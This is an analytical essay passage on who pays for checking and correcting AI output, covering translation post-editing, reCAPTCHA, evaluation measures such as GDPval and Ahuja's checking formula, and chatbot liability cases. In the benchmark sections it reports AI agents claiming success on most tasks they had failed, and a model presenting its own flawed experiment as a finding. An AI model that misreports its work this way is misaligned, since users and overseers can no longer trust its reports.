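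Measured productivity rises by 50% in both self-service rows, although a booking in the last row takes more human time than before. This assumes that statisticians treat a booking made by the customer as the same product as one made by an agent. If they counted it as a smaller service, the measured gain would shrink. Governments collect data on unpaid work, for example through the American Time Use Survey, but the standard productivity figures exclude those hours.

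Customers also tend to overlook the cost. In his New York Times essay *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork* (2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes this to "opportunity cost neglect", the tendency to ignore what we give up when we spend time instead of money. In his example, people who do an accountant's job themselves notice the fee they didn't pay but rarely the evening they spent.

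### The laundress and the washing machine

Frey's main precedent is laundry. In many 19th-century cities, even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid someone else to wash their clothes, because the work meant hauling water, boiling linen and scrubbing by hand for most of a week. Washing machines, running water and detergents made the work much lighter. Households bought the machines and did their own washing, and laundresses lost their jobs.

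The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, best known for *More Work for Mother* (1983), found that housewives then did more housework than before, more often and to a higher standard. As Frey summarises it, men stopped wearing detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and children changed their clothes daily instead of weekly. Similarly, in the previous section's example, a more accurate tool led to more checking because the worker used it for more tasks.

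Frey sees the same shift in self-checkouts, online travel booking and banking apps, and argues that AI extends it to work that used to require years of training. Roughly one in four Americans used AI to help file their taxes, and by January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. These figures count the people who use AI for such tasks, but not how long they spend or whether they would otherwise have paid a professional. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor or ignored it.

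The comparison with laundry also fits correction work only loosely. A washing machine seldom makes mistakes that its owner has to look for, so the owner's remaining work is loading, hanging and ironing. A chatbot that drafts a tax return does most of the task, but the user still has to check whether the return is right, which is the part that most needs an accountant's knowledge.

In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Diane Coyle argues that companies have cut costs and raised profit margins by passing tasks from employees to users, and that there is remarkably little evidence that consumers benefit. Her term "time tax" refers to the time people lose to chatbots that can't answer their question, or to comparison websites with too many insurance policies and air fares. She says people accept this loss as a normal part of using digital services.

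### What customers get in return

Customers may benefit through lower prices. Suppose an employee costs the travel company $30 an hour, so dropping the 20-minute task saves $10 per booking. If competition forces the company to pass on the whole saving, the customer receives $10 for 14 minutes, or about $43 an hour. If checking takes 15 minutes, the rate is $26 an hour. If the company keeps half the saving, the two rates fall to $21 and $13. A customer who values an hour at $30 gains only in the first case, while a student with free afternoons might accept all four.

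The older process also took customers' time. *What Looks Like Busywork Is Mostly Rent*, a blog post by MPT Solutions replying to Frey, claims that a holiday booking that took 90 minutes of calls and callbacks with an agent takes 5 minutes online. The figures are unsourced, but the general point is sound. The 14 minutes in the example are a new burden only if the customer used to spend no time on the booking, and a customer who used to wait on hold for 20 minutes now spends less time.

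For people who could never have afforded a professional, the alternative is no help at all. Frey acknowledges this and cites a man who said his family had used Anthropic's Claude to cut a hospital bill from $195,000 to under $33,000 by finding duplicate charges and coding errors. Similarly, when washing machines became cheap enough for the middle class, millions of families could have clean clothes regularly.

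MPT Solutions argues that this example undermines Frey's thesis because the people the hospital and insurers paid to catch such errors had missed them, so the family did not take over work that a professional had been doing well. This seems right, since the family was paying for other people's mistakes before any AI was involved, and the software made those mistakes easier to find. The example shows AI reducing a burden on users, but it is one man's account. Hospitals also often accept less than their list prices, so the $162,000 reduction can't be attributed to the errors alone.

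MPT Solutions distinguishes two kinds of service that Frey treats together. Some intermediaries mainly controlled access, such as a travel agent reading out a timetable that the customer can now see. Others contribute judgment, such as a doctor who asks about a symptom the patient hadn't thought to mention. Frey similarly argues that self-service users get answers to the questions they ask, while an expert would tell them what to ask. A customer can check a flight time in seconds, but a taxpayer can't easily spot a deduction missing from a return, just as a doctor may not notice a diagnosis missing from a scribe's note. Self-service therefore tends to leave the most errors where the customer knows least.

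### Who decides how much to check

The previous section's rule, that a check is worthwhile when V < p × d × (H − R), counts all the harm H that a leftover error does. If the person deciding bears only a part of it, h, that person gains from checking only when:

V < p × d × (h − R)

With the old tool from the 20-minute example, the condition becomes 6 < 0.24 × (h − 10), so h has to be more than 35 minutes. Someone who bears less than 35 of the 60 minutes of harm will skip the check, even though checking would save 6 minutes per task overall. Two economic models from 2026 develop this idea, one for a worker and one for a firm.

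In the model by Huang and colleagues, two abilities determine whether a worker does a task by hand, has AI do it and checks the result, or has AI do it without checking. "Execution efficiency" is how little effort the worker needs to do the task by hand, and "verification reliability" is how many errors the worker catches for a given amount of effort.

Their illustrative example shows how the choice can go wrong. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand takes the worker 3 units of effort, the payoffs are as follows.

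| Choice | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked by someone good at finding errors | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

In this model, a worker who is good at finding errors will choose to check, and both the worker and the employer gain. A worker who is bad at it gets so little from each minute of checking that their best choice is to skip it, which leaves the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. That worker has less to lose from a failure than the employer does, and doesn't skip checking out of laziness or overconfidence.

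A more reliable AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose another worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand and is also bad at finding errors. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand, for a payoff of 3.5 instead of 3.1 for handing it over unchecked. If the AI improves to 70%, handing the task over unchecked gives a payoff of 3.8, so the worker switches. The chance of success then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The switch is abrupt because the model lets workers hand over a task only entirely or not at all. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with reliance on AI, some workers handed over only part of their work and the transition became smoother.

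They also fitted the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays twice, once alone and once with AI, at least two weeks apart. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case but matched the experts' labels in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% alone. The difference in accuracy is only two X-rays, so this example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

When a company passes the task to its customers, they take the worker's place, and the company may not suffer from a failure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this side of the problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of doing a task with AI is falling fast, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Checking is most expensive where mistakes take years to show up. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

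How much a firm spends on checking then depends on what they call the "priced liability wedge", meaning how much of the harm from unchecked failures the firm actually pays for, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, disclosure rules or lost reputation. Leaving out their notation, the firm compares the cost of checking with:

cost to the firm of each failure × share of AI work that is bad × share that goes unchecked × amount of AI work

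Suppose a firm's AI produces 1,000 documents, 10% of them are bad, and 40% go unchecked. Customers then receive 40 bad documents. If each one costs the firm $100, the firm would pay up to $2,000 for extra checking that halves the number of bad documents customers receive. If customers bear $80 of that $100, the firm would pay only up to $400. If they bear all of it, the firm would pay nothing, although the harm to customers is greater.

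This model explains why a firm might check too little, but Catalini and colleagues don't measure the wedge in any industry, and it is rarely zero. Deloitte Australia had to repay part of its fee after an outsider found invented references in its report. But an airline or bank normally pays nothing when its chatbot wastes ten minutes of a customer's time, and such errors are more common than ones that lead to a refund.

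### Translators can send an invoice

If correction work falls on users because nobody has to pay for it, paid correction work should follow a different pattern. Translation is the best test, because agencies now routinely hire people for post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch.

In China, about 40% of companies' translation tasks now combine machine translation with post-editing, and nearly 30% involve no human translator, according to industry figures that the journalist Fan Wenyang (樊文扬, 2026) reports in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*. In Europe, more than half of language companies' projects now involve machine translation, according to a 2025 industry survey that Girletti and Lefer (2025) cite in *Lost in compensation*.

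Post-editors usually earn less per word than translators. *MTPE in 2026*, a price guide from the translation company ICS-translate, lists light post-editing, which only makes a text usable, at 40% to 50% of the rate for human translation, and full post-editing at 50% to 70%. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) also gives 50% to 70%, but its per-word prices for post-editing ($0.05 to $0.15) are a third to a half of those for human translation ($0.15 to $0.30).

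Girletti and Lefer collected rates from the translators themselves. They surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, or 40% less. A post-editor therefore has to get through words 1.67 times as fast to earn the same amount per hour. (Revising another person's translation paid only €0.03 a word, so agencies do pay more for correcting a machine than for correcting a colleague.)

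Pay per word also makes translators bear the cost of a bad machine draft. Suppose a translator earns €50 an hour translating 500 words from scratch, and an agency pays €0.06 a word for post-editing. If a good draft lets the translator post-edit 900 words an hour, hourly pay rises to €54. If a poor draft takes as long to fix as translating from scratch, hourly pay falls to €30, while the agency pays the same per word. Under an hourly rate, the client would pay for the extra time. In both countries, most of the freelancers Girletti and Lefer surveyed preferred hourly rates for post-editing because these reflect the draft's quality. But Belgian agencies mostly paid by the word, and in 81% of cases they applied a discount for text that translation software had matched with earlier work.

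Chinese translators describe a similar squeeze. In *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a profile of four translators, the business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports that agencies began cutting their rates in 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters each time. Many agencies also began having translators proofread AI drafts, which pays less but still takes a fair amount of work. Offers of 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters are now common at the bottom of the market, while translators who find clients directly can still get 200 or more.

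Few translators can avoid this work. In a 2025 survey by the agency GTS Translation, 88% of freelancers had done post-editing and 49% did it frequently. But tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing* reports that only 212 of the 3,300 people contacted replied. Its margin of error of about 7 points assumes those 212 were a random sample, and people with strong feelings about post-editing were probably more likely to answer.

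Surveys also give conflicting results on rates in general. The European industry survey found that freelancers' prices fell in 2024, for the first time in the survey's history. Another European survey that year, which Girletti and Lefer also cite, found that rates had risen or held steady for about 70% of its 600 respondents. Belgian agencies' translation rates had stayed at about €0.10 a word since 2018, which is a cut after inflation.

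### Unpaid correction, a few seconds at a time

reCAPTCHA is a useful contrast because it also produced corrected text for an organisation that wanted it, but the people who did the correcting received no money. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, originally by asking visitors to type some distorted letters. In 2007, Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began using words from scanned books and newspapers instead. Google bought the system in 2009 and used it to help digitise books.

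As von Ahn and colleagues explained in *Science* in 2008, two programs first tried to read each scanned page. If their readings of a word differed, or the word wasn't in a dictionary, the system showed it to a website visitor beside a second word whose spelling was already known. A visitor who typed the known word correctly was probably human, so the system counted their answer to the unknown word as a vote. Once enough votes agreed, it accepted the spelling. This raised the share of words transcribed correctly from 83.5% to 99.1%, about the accuracy that professional transcribers guarantee.

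In its first year, reCAPTCHA ran on more than 40,000 websites, and visitors corrected over 440 million words. Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that this equaled transcribing about 17,600 books by hand, since about a quarter of the words in a book needed a person to read them. In a 2011 talk, von Ahn put the rate at roughly 100 million words a day.

The value of this labor is much less certain. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) estimates that people spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA over 13 years, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages, or about $7.45 an hour, close to the US federal minimum wage. But the total includes later versions that ask people to tick a box or pick out pictures of traffic lights, so it is far more than the value of the corrected text.

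The extra time users spent was also much smaller than the total suggests. Websites wanted to keep out automated programs anyway, and von Ahn and colleagues found that typing two real words took about as long as typing one string of random letters, so by that measure the corrections added almost no time. The websites got free protection, and readers got searchable books and newspapers. Users had no say in the matter, though, and many never knew that they were correcting anything. A Gmail user sued Google, claiming that it had profited unfairly from this work, but in 2016 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, in part because the work had taken the user only a few seconds.

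### Does bargaining power explain the difference?

Some evidence from translation suggests that post-editors bear less of the cost when they work for direct clients than when they work for agencies. In Switzerland, 60% of the post-editors whom Girletti and Lefer surveyed worked for direct clients, while in Belgium 80% worked for agencies and only 16% had direct clients. Swiss freelancers charged direct clients about 94 francs an hour for post-editing, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising human translations. Belgian freelancers who worked for agencies took a 40% cut, and many of those surveyed said that agencies' rates were not negotiable.

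The two groups differ in other ways, however. The Swiss freelancers had worked for 22 years on average and the Belgians for 16.5, and prices in Switzerland are higher. Only 25 Swiss freelancers gave an exact hourly rate for post-editing. When a freelancer works for a direct client, no agency takes a share. Agencies are also under pressure, since clients can order less work or demand a lower price.

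Bargaining power seems to affect how much post-editors earn, but it can't explain why they earn anything. Belgian freelancers who had to accept whatever an agency offered still got paid. The agency needs a skilled person to correct the text, and that person will stop working if they aren't paid. This isn't true when someone checks a chatbot's answer about their own tax return. The company already has what it wants from the user, and a user who stops checking mainly hurts themselves.

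Some translators also put up with poor pay because they like the work. Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) surveyed 216 freelance translators in the UK in October 2023 for *Love’s labour’s found?*. Respondents were strongly dissatisfied with their earnings and prospects, and blamed new technology, downward pressure on prices and a market dominated by fewer companies. Most still described their work as fulfilling. People who don't want to leave have less bargaining power, even if they could easily invoice the agency for more.

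With reCAPTCHA, the small size of each contribution matters more than bargaining power. Ten seconds at the US minimum wage is worth about two cents, so arranging the payment would cost more than the payment itself, and users have little reason to demand it. If one visitor refused to type the word, Google could also count on another to do it. Each travel customer loses more time, 14 minutes, but an individual still has little reason to fight over that amount, even if the total is enormous.

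Users do better when they act together. Deaf viewers got captions on Netflix through a lawsuit by their national association, after individual requests to video makers had mostly failed. People whose names Word marked as mistakes got Microsoft to update its dictionaries through a public campaign. In both cases a company took over work that many people had been doing separately. Atlanta's laundresses also had power as a group, and when they went on strike in the 1880s, linen piled up across the city. But users can't put similar pressure on a company by refusing to check its chatbot's answers at home.

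Post-editors could lose what power they have if clients decide they can do without correction. Nearly 30% of Chinese companies' translation tasks already go out with no human involvement, and readers have to deal with any errors in those texts. Peng Tianyang, the dean who presented the figures in Fan Wenyang's report, said no reputable publisher would print a raw machine translation. A publisher has its name on the cover and readers who may complain in public, so it has good reason to keep paying someone to check.

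## How should correction work be counted when an AI system is evaluated?

A company choosing an AI system usually has only an accuracy score to go by, which measures how often the system makes errors but not how much work they cause. A publisher that hires post-editors to correct machine translations, by contrast, knows the cost of correction from their invoices.

Suppose a manager leaves a voice message: "Please do not pay the invoice from the printers before Maria has checked the three figures on the second page." One speech recogniser omits "the" before "printers", and another omits "not". Each transcript lacks one of twenty words, so both have a word error rate of 5%.

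Nobody needs to restore the missing "the". Restoring "not" takes a second, but the accounts assistant first has to notice that it is missing, and the sentence makes sense without it. The assistant can only find the error by playing the recording. If the assistant doesn't play it, the firm pays the invoice early, and Maria may spend an hour getting money back.

### Measures that come closer

Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez designed the NER model to score live captions by how much each error matters:

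NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E covers editing errors, such as leaving out a phrase, and R covers words the software misrecognized. A grader weights each error at 0.25 if viewers can still follow the caption without trouble, 0.5 if they lose a piece of information, and 1 if the caption gives them a false but believable meaning. The usual pass mark is 98%. The message without "the" scores 98.7% and passes, while the message without "not" scores 94.7% and fails.

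The score is still an average, so one serious error barely changes it in a long text. In a 1,000-word transcript, the missing "not" would leave a score of 99.9%. Captions could pass with 20 serious errors per 1,000 words, which is nearly three a minute at 145 words a minute. Someone also has to compare the captions with the sound and judge each error, and graders won't always agree.

Translation researchers count the repairs themselves, using the human-targeted edit rate. A person corrects the machine's draft with as few changes as possible until it is fluent and means the right thing. Then:

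edit rate = number of edits ÷ words in the corrected version

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. For the voice message, the rate would be 5% for the transcript without "not" and 0% for the one without "the", because a corrector would leave "from printers" alone.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how long correction takes, though. Correcting a wrong date takes one edit, but the translator has to consult the source to know that it is wrong, while fixing a clumsy sentence may take six edits and hardly any thought. The edit rate also omits the time spent checking, so a perfect draft scores 0% even though the translator had to read all of it against the original.

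Corrected words per minute divides the words in the finished text by all the time spent dictating, checking and correcting. In Larson and Mowatt's dictation test at Microsoft, people spoke at about 102 words a minute, but corrections brought the rate down to 9. Timing ends when the user is satisfied with the text, so someone who misses a dropped "not" gets a faster score than someone who finds and fixes it. The measure therefore needs to be reported with a count of the remaining errors.

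Time to an acceptable result extends the same idea to any task. It is measured from the first request until the output meets an agreed standard, including failed attempts. Suppose a tool gets eight of ten tasks right in 8 minutes each, and the user gives up on the other two after 15 minutes and does them by hand in 20. The average is 13.4 minutes, but a developer that counts only the successes would report 8. The result also depends on who sets the standard. In the audit of AI scribes, that choice moved the share of notes counted as faulty from 28% to 97%.

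### How tests of real work treat review

In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with experienced professionals, Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the speed-ups from this formula:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

Here w is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's result to the expert's. Experts estimated how long the work took them by hand, and other professionals checked those estimates. Software logged the review time, which is how long graders took the first time they assessed a task. For each OpenAI model, the table shows how fast the work would be as a multiple of an unaided expert's speed.

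| Model | Beats the expert (w) | Nobody reviews | Review once, redo failures by hand | Keep asking for new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The models that look fastest without review are the slowest once an expert has to review their work and redo what falls short. GPT-4o would make the expert about 15% slower than working alone. Reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a model has to beat the expert more than 27% of the time to save any time. Costs follow the same pattern, with GPT-5's 474-fold saving shrinking to 1.18-fold after review and redoing.

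The formula is pessimistic because it counts every losing attempt as work the expert must redo. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts, only about 29% of the ratings they gave were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the losing attempts, or about 18% of all tasks, the speed-up would be about 2.2-fold instead of 1.12-fold.

The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's prompts spelled out each task in full. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an office, someone has to spend time supplying that context.

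OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer software, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times are estimated by simulation and don't include the time a person would need to check the result.

Some tests measure only whether the work passes, not how much correction it needs. One is the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built from paid freelance projects. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes it as more realistic than GDPval, whose tasks experts devised. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5% by mid-2026. Because an almost finished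 project and a useless one both count as failures, the percentage doesn't show how much work it would take to correct them.

Failures also take more work to find when the software reports success. In one analysis of AutomationBench, a test of multi-step tasks across business apps, GPT-5.4 reported success on 84% of the tasks it failed, and Google's Gemini did so on 91%. The figures come from the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* published by Zapier, which sells automation software. Users of such an agent have to check the tasks it reports as done as well as those it reports as failed.

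In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models against the standard it expects of its own staff, using 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each result against a list of things an employee would have to get right, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted it.

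A score of this kind reflects repair work better than a pass or fail does, but it counts items on a list rather than the minutes needed to fix them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Even if that mistake lowered the score by only a few points, someone would have had to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

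Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard on any task in November, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer using only the index would expect them to need the same amount of correction. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model decide whether its own work needs correcting.

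Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step, and it probably helps that a chart is quick to check.

### Checking compared with doing

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, argues that whether a tool pays depends on how much checking costs compared with doing the work. Let c be the time a full check takes divided by the time the task takes by hand, and w the chance that the result passes. If the user redoes failures from scratch, and set-up takes no time, then:

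time with the tool ÷ time by hand = c + (1 − w)

The tool saves time whenever w is greater than c. In GDPval, c was 0.27.

Suppose finding a dozen facts in a fund's documents takes 30 minutes by hand, and checking them against the passages the tool cites takes 3. Then c is 0.1, and the tool saves time if it is right more than 10% of the time. Now suppose deciding which regulatory category a client belongs in takes 30 minutes, and checking the decision takes 28 because the checker has to apply the same rules again. The tool now has to be right more than 93% of the time. In Ahuja's tests, models were right 100% of the time when extracting facts and 89% when categorising clients. At those accuracies, and with the invented times above, the tool would save 27 minutes on the facts and add about one minute to each categorisation.

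Ahuja concludes that a tool's value depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output a person still has to check. The two have equal weight in the formula, since cutting c by ten points saves as much as raising w by ten. But the available tools often differ little in accuracy and can differ a lot in how much checking they need.

Ahuja tested this with four models on six document tasks from financial services, comparing three setups for each model. Where the model gave a confidence level for each item, a reviewer could check the least certain items first and stop once no more than 1% of all items were likely to be both wrong and unchecked. Ahuja chose the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

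| Set-up | Items right | Items a person must check | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 trials |
| Model cites sources and gives its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Model also re-reads and corrects its own output | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

A buyer comparing accuracy would choose the plain set-up, which leaves twice as much to check. The self-correcting version took 2.3 times as long as the plain one. Ahuja calls the self-correcting version the only set-up that exceeded the error limit, but by this count it did so only once more than the version that cites its sources.

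The study also shows that a successful demonstration proves little. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 got everything right in a single run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that also required accuracy across all cases, consistent answers, traceable sources and useful confidence levels.

Ahuja did not time reviewers, so the study doesn't measure c. The 49% is a share of items, and the items a model is least sure of may well be the slowest to check. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones. On summaries of real filings, a correct item had a higher confidence level than a wrong one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so a reviewer could not safely skip many of those items.

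### A scorecard for a chatbot

A deployer could record how much time each person spends on checking and on repair, what an hour of that time is worth, how evenly the work is shared, and how many errors remain. Recording the same information for the old process would show what changed.

A hypothetical energy supplier answers 10,000 customers' questions a month. On its phone line, each customer waits 7 minutes and talks to an agent for 8. Agents give 4% of customers a wrong answer. Half of those customers notice and call again, and the rest each later lose 40 minutes, for example in a billing dispute.

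The supplier then moves all the questions to a chatbot. Most customers spend 4 minutes asking their question and 2 checking the answer against their bill. One in six of them gets a wrong answer, and five-sixths of those customers notice and phone an agent. The chatbot handles questions about prepayment meters badly. The 1,000 customers with these meters spend twice as long asking and checking, get a wrong answer half the time, and notice only half of the errors. Staff spend 100 hours a month reading a sample of conversations.

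| Hours a month | Phone line | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answering calls | 1,360 | 200 |
| Staff reading conversations | 0 | 100 |
| Customers asking their question | 2,500 | 733 |
| Customers checking the answer | 0 | 367 |
| Customers phoning after a wrong answer | 50 | 375 |
| Customers dealing with leftover errors | 133 (200 errors) | 333 (500 errors) |
| All customers' time | 2,683 | 1,808 |

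The chatbot does well overall, cutting staff time by more than three-quarters and customers' time by a third, even though customers now spend 742 hours checking answers and fixing errors. The supplier's managers would probably see instead that 85% of conversations ended without a call to an agent. That figure includes as successes the 500 people who unknowingly left with a wrong answer.

| Minutes per customer | 9,000 other customers | 1,000 with prepayment meters |
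|---|---|---|
| Asking | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Checking | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Phoning after a wrong answer | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Leftover errors | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| Total with the chatbot | 9.2 | 25.8 |
| Total by phone | 16.1 | 16.1 |

Most customers save about 7 minutes, and those with prepayment meters lose almost 10. An average for all 10,000 would hide the loss.

An evaluation should count errors that could injure someone separately, without assigning them a monetary value. If the chatbot tells two customers who smell gas to book an engineer for next week, the supplier shouldn't be able to offset those errors against hours saved elsewhere.

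### Where the scorecard can mislead

Unpaid time has no obvious price. If the supplier used each customer's wage, a pensioner's hour would count for nothing. Using one figure for everyone is fairer, but the choice of figure can decide whether a change appears worthwhile. Suppose the supplier considers sending customers with prepayment meters back to the phone line. This would take about 103 more hours of agents' time, or $3,080 a month at $30 an hour, and save those customers 161 hours. If their time is worth $15 an hour, the change costs more than it saves, but at $20 it saves more than it costs. The scorecard should therefore give hours as well as money, so that readers can apply their own figure. Even paid time is hard to price. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each occupation, and acknowledge that this probably undervalues the time of experts as experienced as theirs.

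Measuring all this also takes time. GDPval's graders needed more than an hour for each comparison. The supplier's task is easier because, at 6 minutes each, 1,000 conversations can be checked in 100 hours. That is enough to estimate a leftover error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. But transcripts don't record what customers do after they close the chat. To measure that, the supplier would have to time some volunteers, because people's own estimates are unreliable. The programmers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI had sped them up.

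Automated grading is cheaper. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. Graders can also work from a wrong answer key. An error in one of Ahuja's keys led to two models being marked wrong for the right answer. No automatic check caught it, and Ahuja found it only because a result looked implausible.

A deployer can also improve its score without improving the service. If the supplier hides its phone number, fewer customers get through and they spend fewer hours phoning about wrong answers, but the errors remain as leftover errors. A captioning company that grades its own work under the NER model has a reason to class serious errors as minor. Cheating is harder if someone outside the team that runs the system picks conversations at random and counts customers who gave up as failures.

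As in the 20-minute example, the count for the old process has to include people's own mistakes. If the supplier left agents' wrong answers out of the phone column, customers would appear to save 692 hours a month instead of 875. GDPval's formula has this flaw because it assumes that the expert's own result is always good enough and needs no review, although the model's version was preferred in about 23% of the second ratings of GPT-5's losing attempts. Ahuja requires 99% accuracy without testing whether people doing the same work achieve it. The supplier should sample its agents' answers before it introduces the chatbot, because afterwards agents will mostly hear from customers whose questions the chatbot got wrong.

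## What does the law say about who must find and repair errors?

No general law requires the energy supplier in the last example to count the minutes its customers spend correcting errors. Statutes and courts deal with correction work indirectly, by deciding who must check an output before anyone relies on it and who pays when an error gets through.

### Deployers

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

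In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained "why customers should have to double-check" one part of its website against another. He also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling it "remarkable".

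The check would have taken one click, but a customer who read both pages would have learned only that they disagreed. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should know which was accurate. Because only the airline knew its own policy, no one else could repair the error.

The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The decision came 15 months after Moffatt first applied for the refund. The award did not cover the time Moffatt spent on emails and on preparing the case without a lawyer. Moffatt had claimed only the difference in fares, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether to compensate Moffatt for that time.

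A German appeal court has since taken a similar view. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that in May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic clinic responsible for its chatbot, which had falsely told people that the clinic's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic surgery. A consumer association brought the case, and the court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

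DLA Piper found no comparable decision in the United States. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence of "comparative fault", which might let a company argue that the customer should have checked.

All of these rules apply after an error has done harm. A US rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, requires a check beforehand. If a health care organisation covered by the law uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical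 Text'*, the health department justified the rule with studies that found error rates too high for use in health settings.

The rule was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. It also requires language help to be free to the patient, and a hospital can't require patients to bring or pay for their own interpreter. At the post-editing prices of $0.05 to $0.15 a word mentioned earlier, checking a 500-word discharge sheet would cost the hospital $25 to $75. The patient could not do this check, because someone who doesn't read English can't compare the translation with the original.

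The rule has gaps. The department decided against requiring human review of every machine translation (Nguyen, 2026, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*). In December 2024 it also accepted that in an emergency the translator may have to review the text afterwards, "as soon as practicable", and said that patients should be warned of possible errors. Until that review, patients have an unchecked translation and can't act on the warning.

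California's AB 3030 lets health care providers send patients AI-generated messages that no human has reviewed, as long as they attach a disclaimer. A provider can therefore choose between paying someone to check a message and leaving the patient to do it. The federal rule on critical translations still applies. Another California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI output that no human has reviewed from the legal definition of a translation. It was pending in the state senate in May 2026.

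### Users who have been warned

OpenAI has long displayed a warning under ChatGPT's text box that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A defamation case in Georgia raised the question of whether such a warning makes users responsible for errors.

In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025.

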